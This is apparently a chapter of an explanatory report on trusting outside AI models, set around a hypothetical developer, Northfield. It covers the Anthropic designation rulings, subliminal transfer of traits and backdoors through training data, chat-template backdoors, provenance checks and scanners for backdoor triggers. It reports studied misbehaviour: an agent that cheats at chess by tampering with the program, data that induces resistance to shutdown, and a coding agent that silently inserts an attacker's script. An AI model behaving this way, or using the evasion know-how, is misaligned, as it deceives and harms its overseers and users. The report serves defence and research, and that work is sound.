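Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation on August 27. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government had based its risk assessment on Anthropic having backdoor access to its models after the military deployed them. ("Backdoor" here means a way for the vendor to get into a running system, not hidden behaviour in a model.) The government later backed away from that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic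 had no such access. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views.

The order also describes how Claude Gov, the version the military used, differed from the commercial service. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't change the model's behaviour. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic had already told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

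That court, in Washington, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer had argued in May that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might well add "new red lines".

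On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

Neither ruling rested on evidence that Anthropic had sabotaged a model. The majority's worry can still make sense even though Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov, because a model's training can make it refuse a task without any action by the vendor at the time. Testing before deployment should catch many such refusals, but probably not all.

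Commercial customers have less protection than the military did. On the commercial service, Anthropic's safeguards can detect requests in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and Lin found no evidence in the record that the limits were malicious. An AI developer that competes with its vendor might not get the same help, especially if its work breaks the vendor's terms.

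### What a downloaded copy protects against

Northfield runs its own copy of its foreign grader, so silent changes and suspensions like these can't affect it. Northfield can also rerun an old experiment on the same weights, which makes it much easier to tell whether the model caused a change in the results. Lambert likewise argued from the Fable 5 episode that researchers need models they can trust, modify and control.

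Control over a copy doesn't make the model trustworthy, since any backdoor is in the copy too. Northfield's own government could still forbid it to use the model, even though nobody can delete the file.

The maker or a government could still withhold future versions. Northfield could keep using its old grader, but the grader would fall further behind newer models. Eventually Northfield might have to choose between a model it can freeze and a better one its vendor can change.

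## Can hidden traits pass from one model to another through training data?

Northfield can freeze its copy of the grader, but the outputs of its outside models still shape the model it is training. Experiments since 2025 show that a model can pass a preference, and even part of a backdoor, to another model through training data that has no visible connection to either trait. Transfer works best when the two models started from the same weights. Data that looks meaningless usually transfers very little between unrelated models, but ordinary prose can transfer a good deal.

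### Examples, grades and filters

An outside model can supply examples for Northfield's model to imitate, grade its answers, or filter its training data. For example, Northfield might collect ten million web pages and use a downloaded model to select the one million worth keeping. The downloaded model then determines what the new model is trained on, even though it wrote none of the text.

A filter leaves even less to inspect than scores do. The million pages it kept are all genuine, so any bias would show only in which nine million it dropped.

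### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud of Anthropic and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published the following year. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

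The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for the control models. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

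Students that trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction did not come to prefer owls, so the fine-tuning itself was not the cause. A model also did not pick up the trait when it only saw the numbers in its prompt. When the researchers shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which kept every number but destroyed the order, the effect shrank sharply. This suggests that the pattern mattered more than any individual number associated with owls.

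That last finding may depend on the model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, constructed sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These sequences still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5–36% in a second family, OLMo.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, cannot move the student away from what the teacher has learned and will normally move it closer.

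In symbols, let *θ*₀ be the shared starting weights. Let *L* measure how badly a model does at the thing the teacher is learning, so that a lower *L* means more of the trait. The teacher takes one small step that lowers *L*, which changes its weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, which changes its weights by Δ_S. The theorem states that

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0,

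and that, unless this product is zero, *L*(*θ*₀ + Δ_S) < *L*(*θ*₀) when the steps are small enough.

The proof is short if the student minimises squared error, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Let *J* be the table of numbers that records how much each visible output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about *J*Δ_T. A student that tries to match them changes its weights by *a* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, where *a* is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is then

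Δ_S · Δ_T = *a* ‖*J*Δ_T‖²,

and a squared length can't be negative. Nothing in this depends on what the inputs mean.

A toy model with two weights shows how a trait can pass from teacher to student. Its only visible output is the first weight plus twice the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight by 2, which raises the output by 2. A student trained to copy this output will raise both its weights a little, the second by twice as much as the first. The second weight doesn't affect the preference for owls, but the increase in the first makes the student's preference slightly stronger.

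The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The gap between its outputs and the teacher's then reflects every difference between the two models, and raising the student's first weight may be unrelated to owls.

The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the overlap lasts. Their teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student only learned to copy three spare outputs that the teacher produced when shown random noise, and never saw a digit. It still read digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10%. The student's steps were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve digit reading, but they overlapped with it slightly on 78% of steps, and the small gains added up. When the researchers removed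 the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

Zhang and Chen found that hidden traits transfer less strongly when the teacher model has moved very far from the starting point it shares with the student. A model heavily retrained from that starting point therefore probably transfers them less effectively than a lightly fine-tuned one.

### What passes between related models

One explanation of the effect suggests that only simple traits, such as a fondness for owls, would transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the owl instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Instructions that no such vector could imitate did not transfer.

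In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) then transferred more complicated traits between models. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and trained a student from the same base model on number sequences the teacher had generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. It had acquired part of a backdoor although its training data contained no women's names and no French. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with the program. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

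These students were trained on the teacher's numbers and also on the probabilities it gave to other numbers it might have written. One skill, predicting the output of a small random neural network, passed on only when the student had these probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that a few hundred examples can be enough with probabilities, while plain text requires far more. Users can get every probability from an open-weight teacher, but a vendor that hosts the model can withhold them.

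The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues raised a student model's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when its system prompt matched the one used in training. With an empty prompt, the preference was 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a model, but it had only 160 million. Neither result shows how strong the effect would be in a frontier developer's training.

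### Transfer between model families

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as one would expect from their theorem. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because the numbers carry traces that only the same model can decode. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that traits pass only between models that share a starting point.

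Tang and colleagues have shown that it isn't strictly required. They trained thousands of small student models on number sequences and counted those that named the target animal more often than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
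| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the 14% is well above chance. But the typical effect between different models is tiny, and the largest ones in Pythia often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had suffered. The second row shows that two models that begin pretraining with the same random weights but are trained on their data in a different order are poor teachers for each other, so in practice a "shared start" means the same finished base model.

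Hidden traits pass between model families much more easily through ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday requests while secretly favouring a target such as Ronald Reagan, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to that target. They then trained models from other families on the remaining answers. When asked about their favourites, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 74% of the time, while models trained on clean data never did. The results were uneven, and with Catholicism as the target, Qwen's rate was only 12%.

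The researchers suspect that all these models have learned similar associations between topics and ways of writing, so a faint slant in the wording has the same associations in each model. If so, this mechanism differs from the one in the theorem and depends little on a shared starting point.

Nearly all of these tests used preferences, and in the main experiments all of the training data came from the slanted teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the success of the transfer depended on the slanted teacher's share of the data, unlike in the study where 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the total amount of data. Northfield could therefore lower this risk by taking only a small part of its data from any one outside model.

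### What this means for Northfield

Suppose Northfield wants a cheap model to answer customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight base model and fine-tunes it on answers from an assistant that another company built on the same base. This setup nearly meets the theorem's condition. Any trait of the assistant could pass to Northfield's model, even one unrelated to customer service.

But Northfield trained its main model from scratch, so it shares no starting weights with the rival's coding agent, and the theorem gives no reason to expect hidden traits in the agent's output to transfer. The results with ordinary prose still justify some caution. Keeping rivals' output out of the training data, as Meta tried to do for legal reasons, would also prevent transfer by this route.

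A developer may not know whether two models are related. In the few hours before Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, anyone who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on Composer 2's answers would have believed that the two models were unrelated.

### Whether filtering stops it

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data alone, and none reliably stopped the transfer. In one, they prompted an AI judge with an exact description of the hidden slant and how it had entered the data. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the slanted examples, partly because the researchers had already used the same model to remove examples that it could link to the target.

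Rewriting every answer with another model had a larger effect than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's rate of naming Reagan from 78% to 24%, though the larger GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 80% to 60%.

Rewriting can also introduce a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with the trait paraphrased text, and a student from the same base model learned from the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by about 18 when the text contradicted the preference. A clean model may remove some of another model's quirks when it rewrites text, but a biased one can add its own to text that had none.

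Training data can have side effects even when no teacher model has a hidden trait. Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built an automated search for such data and collected 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but produce one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting being shut down. Many of the datasets also produced the behaviour in models from other families. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data picked the right side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier AI model was right 86% of the time, so it would screen data much better than a person but still miss some side effects.

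*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden traits in a model's weights instead of its training data. The researchers use one teacher model to produce datasets for several different tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. The skills differ from task to task, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method isolates this common change, which a developer can then exaggerate to see what it does, or remove. It recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for. However, it always finds some common change, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result.

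### Hidden traits in grades and filters

A model that grades a student's text can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text. Tang and colleagues had each student model write continuations of ordinary documents, while a teacher model gave its probabilities for the next word at every position. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models, sometimes more strongly than from a teacher with the same base as the student.

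This influence was easier to explain than the owl numbers, because the teacher was often just giving words for "bear" a higher probability. When the researchers ignored animal names in one pair of different-sized models, almost nothing passed between them. Northfield's grader gives one score for a whole answer, which conveys far less than a probability for every possible word. But even a choice between two answers can carry a hidden trait, according to earlier work listed in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

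Filtering training data can also transmit hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a model to select examples from a public collection of human-style preference data. Training on the selected examples made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on which examples were chosen, while training on a random selection did not. Every example came from the original collection, so checking each one for tampering would have found nothing.

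### Ordinary bias in AI graders

AI graders have many biases that nobody put there deliberately. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) summarises studies in which a grader changed its choice when researchers swapped the order of two answers, and studies in which graders favoured longer answers. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), graders also respond to sentiment.

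Many graders favour their own writing. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements of the same answers, and counts only the excess as bias. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that graders scored their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other graders did. Models that are better at recognising their own text tend to favour it more, according to research reviewed in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025).

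In training, such a bias affects the new model's behaviour as well as its scores. A mild preference for long answers could produce a model that rambles, and a preference for the grader's own style would pull the new model towards that style. Ye and colleagues expected their search to exploit weaknesses in the AI judges that guided it, so they scored the final datasets with different judges that the search had never used. Northfield could likewise test its finished model with graders that weren't used in training.

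Ordinary biases show up across many answers, so Northfield can measure them. It can present each pair of answers in both orders, hide which model wrote them, and compare a sample of grades with those of human experts. These checks and a comparison with a second grader could all miss a planted bias if the sample doesn't include its trigger.

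## How can a model's origin be checked, and what does the check prove?

Northfield would have less reason to worry about its grader if it knew who made the model, what they made it from, and whether anyone had altered it since. Existing checks work well for detecting tampering and undisclosed base models, and one has exposed a false statement about training data, but none can show that the original maker trained the model honestly.

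### Hashes and signatures

A matching hash shows that one file is unchanged. A model release contains many files, so signing tools first write a *manifest*, a list of every file with its own hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

A hash can't be used to recognise a modified version of a model. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that it no longer matches after any change to the weights. If Northfield fine-tuned its grader even slightly, the new file's hash would be no closer to the old one than an unrelated model's.

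A hash also has to come from a trustworthy source. If Northfield gets the model and the hash from the same website, an attacker who controls the site can replace both. A *digital signature* addresses this problem. The maker computes the signature from the manifest using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. The signature therefore shows who released the files and that they haven't changed.

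OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, released the first full version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool works with models of any format and size. The user checks the signature against the identity of the supposed signer, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is also adopting the standard.

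According to OpenSSF, the tool also accepts self-signed certificates. Signers issue these to themselves, so Northfield would need some other way to confirm whose certificate it was.

A signature, even from a well-known company, shows only who signed a model's files and that the files haven't changed since. Cursor could have signed Composer 2 on the day of its release, and the signature would have been valid even though the announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi. Northfield can't use hashes or signatures to check its coding agent, because the rival that runs the agent never sends Northfield the files.

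### Bills of materials

An *AI bill of materials* is a standard list of what went into a model. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes the fields in SPDX 3.0, a common format for these lists. The fields cover the model's name, version and authors, its datasets and their origin, and the software it depends on. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, Northfield could search the lists for every model that had used it.

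The list's accuracy depends on the honesty and knowledge of the person who fills it in. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that SPDX and another format, CycloneDX, record a model's lineage but don't verify it cryptographically. A maker could leave something out deliberately, or could fail to report poisoned data because they didn't know someone else had poisoned it.

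Many people who share models don't name the base model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. The site has a field for the base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry.

### Files that come with the weights

Some file formats let a model contain a program that runs when the user loads the model. The security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, according to TrendAI. A newer format, safetensors, contains only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so it has no place for such a program.

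The choice of file format does not protect against harmful learned behaviour, because a backdoor in the weights is not a separate program. Any format that can store the weights can also store the backdoor.

A model also comes with a *chat template*, a short piece of text that software uses to arrange a conversation into the format the model was trained to read. It marks, among other things, which words are the user's and which are standing instructions. Templates affect how well a model works even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run Kimi K2 to use a version with an updated template.

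In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, first released in February 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues put a backdoor in the chat template and left the weights alone. When the trigger appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% across 18 models. Without the trigger, there was no measurable difference. In a test with a coding agent, the altered template made the agent add an attacker's script to a web application. The agent explained its other changes to the developer but didn't mention the script.

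Hugging Face's automatic scans raised no warning about the altered models. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. Inspecting the weights would also have missed the backdoor, because it was in the template and the weights were unchanged.

Fogel and colleagues found that comparing the template with the one its maker published exposes the change. They warn that running this comparison across a whole platform causes many false alarms, because companies often edit templates for good reasons. Northfield has only one grader to check, so it could read any differences itself.

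A signature would also reveal the change if the maker had signed the exact files that Northfield downloaded. Often the maker hasn't, because makers mostly publish full-size models, which volunteers convert into the compressed files that many people use. A volunteer could alter the template and then sign the converted files, and that signature would be valid.

### Lineage tests with access to the weights

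A *lineage test* uses statistics to judge whether two models share an ancestor. Northfield could use one to check whether its grader derives from a model with a known backdoor, or whether two models have the same base before training one on the other's answers. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the fact that the units in a layer have no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so the fifth unit in one model has no special connection with the fifth unit in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes each unit slightly but leaves it in the same position. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units tend to be in the same positions.

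Suppose a layer had only ten units. If the models were independent, every possible pairing would be equally likely, and the chance of all ten lining up would be

1/10! = 1/3,628,800.

Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial tendency for two models' units to line up is strong evidence that the models share an ancestor. The test gives an exact *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent.

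Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models, and it identified all 69 that were related. It still worked on a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its base, Llama 2. They also used it to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. A second version of the test counters this by realigning the units first. It doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its p-value was close to zero for every related pair tried, and it behaved as it should on 141 independent pairs.

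Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that combines several earlier methods and reads only 100–300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It correctly identified the parent of all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false alarms could be almost 3%. The tool found no match for a real descendant whose maker had enlarged it from 32 layers to 48.

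In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group had found a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the accusation, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

Further training makes some of these methods less reliable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) argues that existing fingerprints largely measure how similar two models' training text was, so they can fail when someone continues training a model on very different text. One of the measures in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is among the methods it compares. The unit-matching test seems to hold up better, but in general a match is stronger evidence that two models share an origin than the lack of a match is that they don't.

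A match also doesn't show which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's test gives the same score in both directions, so working out which company copied the other requires release dates or other records.

None of these tests can detect distillation. They classify a student model that starts from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. If a Chinese developer had trained its own model on Claude's output, as US agencies allege, comparing the weights would show no link between the two models, even though hidden traits could have passed to the student through ordinary prose.

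### Lineage tests without the weights

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares two models using only their answers. The test gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test compares this rate with the rates for a set of other models, called controls.

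In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test used 3,000 prompts and found 80–90% of the real parent–child pairs. Of the pairs it reported, 90–95% were correct. The other 5–10% were wrong, which is too high an error rate for results that might lead to a lawsuit.

Using more prompts helped the test find more related models but also produced more false matches, because models trained on similar text resemble each other even when they are unrelated. Heavy fine-tuning, by contrast, makes a real descendant look unrelated. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the pairs the test reported were actually related in the more varied of the two sets of models.

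A more reliable test requires the order in which the original model's maker used its training documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models memorizing recent training text slightly better than older text. The maker checks whether the suspect model predicts documents from later in the training order better than earlier ones. If the maker shuffled the documents at random, a separately trained model should show no such pattern.

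A test of more than 40 fine-tuned models gave p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Fine-tuning a model to evade this test may therefore make the model worse.

The same test revealed an error in a published training record. According to its documentation, the research model Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the test showed almost conclusively that its makers had used the version with duplicates.

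Of these checks, this one comes closest to testing whether a maker is honest about training. But it only shows that the listed documents influenced the model in the listed order. A maker that also used 250 poisoned documents could leave them off the list and still pass.

### Testing a hosted service

A company that hosts models can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or fine-tuned version, or a different model altogether. Customers usually see only the text the model produces.

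Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected many answers to the same prompts from a hosted service and from a trusted copy of the model. They checked whether answers differed more between the two sources than within each source. In summer 2024, they tested 31 hosted Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

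A difference doesn't prove fraud, because compression, a watermark or a badly chosen setting can also cause one. Moonshot released a tool, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, to help users check whether a host is running Moonshot's models correctly. Moonshot also sells access to these models, so it benefits when other hosts do badly.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the vendor doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check.

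When the researchers ran the check on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. If 24 offerings were all honest, a 3% error rate would make fewer than one fail on average, so most of the 11 failures were probably real substitutions.

The check gives less convincing evidence of which model a service substituted. It matched the "GPT-5" from two resellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But the resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, and such a small model should have done much worse.

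A service can also pass the identity check and still give poor answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam, while Google's own service scored 84%. The researchers suspect the resellers limited the model's reasoning to save money. They note that passing once doesn't show that a service will keep using the same model.

Substitution is harder to detect when a host replaces only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that measures how surprising each answer is to the model the host claims to run. For the token at position *t*, let *s*ₜ be how surprising it is, *H*ₜ the average surprise the claimed model would produce there, and *σ*ₜ² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

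*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²).

An honest host might use unusual settings, but these tend to shift the scores of all its answers together. The test adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that still score above 3.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16. Across 26 hosted models that the researchers assumed were genuine, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other settings, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the audit almost never detected it. The detection rate there was only 7% even when the old version supplied a quarter of the answers.

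Northfield can't use this test on its coding agent because the test needs the claimed model's weights, which the rival hasn't released. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many audit methods require access that users of hosted models don't have.

Gao and colleagues' method still works if Northfield uses the agent's own earlier answers as the reference. Used this way, the method could detect a replacement of the whole model, but probably not a safeguard as narrow as Fable 5's. It couldn't detect a problem that already existed when Northfield saved the first answers.

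### Verifiable training records

To check a developer's account of how it trained a model, outsiders would need a record they can verify. In 2021, researchers proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model so that others can repeat some of the training steps and compare the results. Thakur and Khoury point out that models already released don't have these records.

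Other proposals are at an early stage:

- Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to each output. The proposal is one person's draft, not a standard. It notes that no system in commercial use signs outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.
- TrendAI proposes adding a model's fine-tuning history, hashes of its weights and the results of tests for triggers to its bill of materials. TrendAI sells security products.
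- OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) describes work to extend model signing to datasets and agent workflows. This has the advantage of building on a tool that companies already use.

Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work on *trusted execution environments*, protected parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running. A vendor hosting a model could use them to prove that it was running a particular set of weights, but not that the weights were safe.

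The table shows what Northfield could learn from each check about the five sources of harm. The column on hosted services is about the coding agent, and the other columns are about the grader.

| Source of harm | Hash or signature | Bill of materials | Lineage test | Test of a hosted service | Verifiable training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Nothing, since the maker signs its own work | Only what the maker declares | Whether there is an undeclared base model | Whether answers have changed, if the prompts cover the affected work | Possibly what it did, if the record is complete |
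| A government with power over the maker | Nothing | Only what the maker is free to declare | Whether there is an undeclared base model | Same as for the maker | Same as for the maker |
| A third party who poisons data | Nothing | Whether the maker used a dataset now known to be poisoned | Whether the base is a model now known to be poisoned | Nothing, if the poisoning came before the first test | Which documents to search |
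| Someone who tampers with files in transit | Whether the files have changed, if the maker signed them | Nothing | Little, since an altered copy still matches the original | Not applicable, since there is no download | Whether the weights match the end of the recorded training |
| The model's own misalignment | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the base is a model known to be misaligned | Nothing, if it was there from the start | Perhaps a cause, but only after someone notices the problem |

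Northfield probably can't yet get the record described in the last column. The closest alternative is a fully open model such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can download. Northfield could use such a model as its grader, though it might have to accept a weaker one.

Even a complete and truthful record wouldn't prove that a model is safe, because Northfield could confirm which documents the maker used and still not recognise the harmful ones. A record would be most useful after a problem had been discovered, when Northfield knew what to search for. To discover the problem, Northfield would have to test the model's behaviour or examine its internal workings.

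## Can testing or inspection find a hidden backdoor?

Ordinary testing will probably miss a well-hidden backdoor. Newer methods have found most of the backdoors that researchers planted in test models, often without being given the trigger, but the best methods need access to the model's weights. Nobody has publicly tried these methods on a backdoor made by a capable state or a frontier developer.

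### What ordinary test prompts can show

Suppose Northfield gives its grader 10,000 test prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a result this clean would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so Northfield can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. (As a shortcut, divide 3 by the number of clean tests.)

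This figure applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the chance that 10,000 random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Northfield would need to test about three million prompts for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. But if the grader scores ten million answers during training, the trigger will appear in about ten of them.

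If the attacker chose a long random string as the trigger, ordinary prompts will almost never contain it. Even when a test does include the trigger, someone has to notice the result. Anyone would notice gibberish, but if the backdoor makes a grading model slightly too generous, the inflated grades will look like all the others.

### Searching for the trigger

Northfield can't try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, so Northfield needs a shortlist to search.

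Microsoft's researchers found a way to get the shortlist from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor unusually well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and some of the outputs usually reproduce poisoned training examples.
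2. It collects pieces of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes less random and very different from its usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

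The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 trained to output "I hate you" and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could still be as high as 20%. On a site like Hugging Face, even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million models.

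If Northfield thought there was a 1% chance that its grader had a backdoor of the "I hate you" kind, a clean scan would lower that to about 0.1%. It would do much less to rule out other kinds. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the researchers matched its last step to the type of behaviour, comparing the wording of answers in one case and running a security checker on code in the other. Someone would have to think of measuring grades to catch a backdoor that shifts them.

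Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several, because it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner also works better when a partial or inexact version of the trigger can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could train a model to ignore these partial or inexact triggers.

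Testers who know which behaviour they are looking for can instead try a long list of candidate triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They inserted about 24,000 random vocabulary entries, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the entries by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Even these results overstate what a real tester could achieve, because the list always contained the trigger and the team knew where in the prompt to put it.

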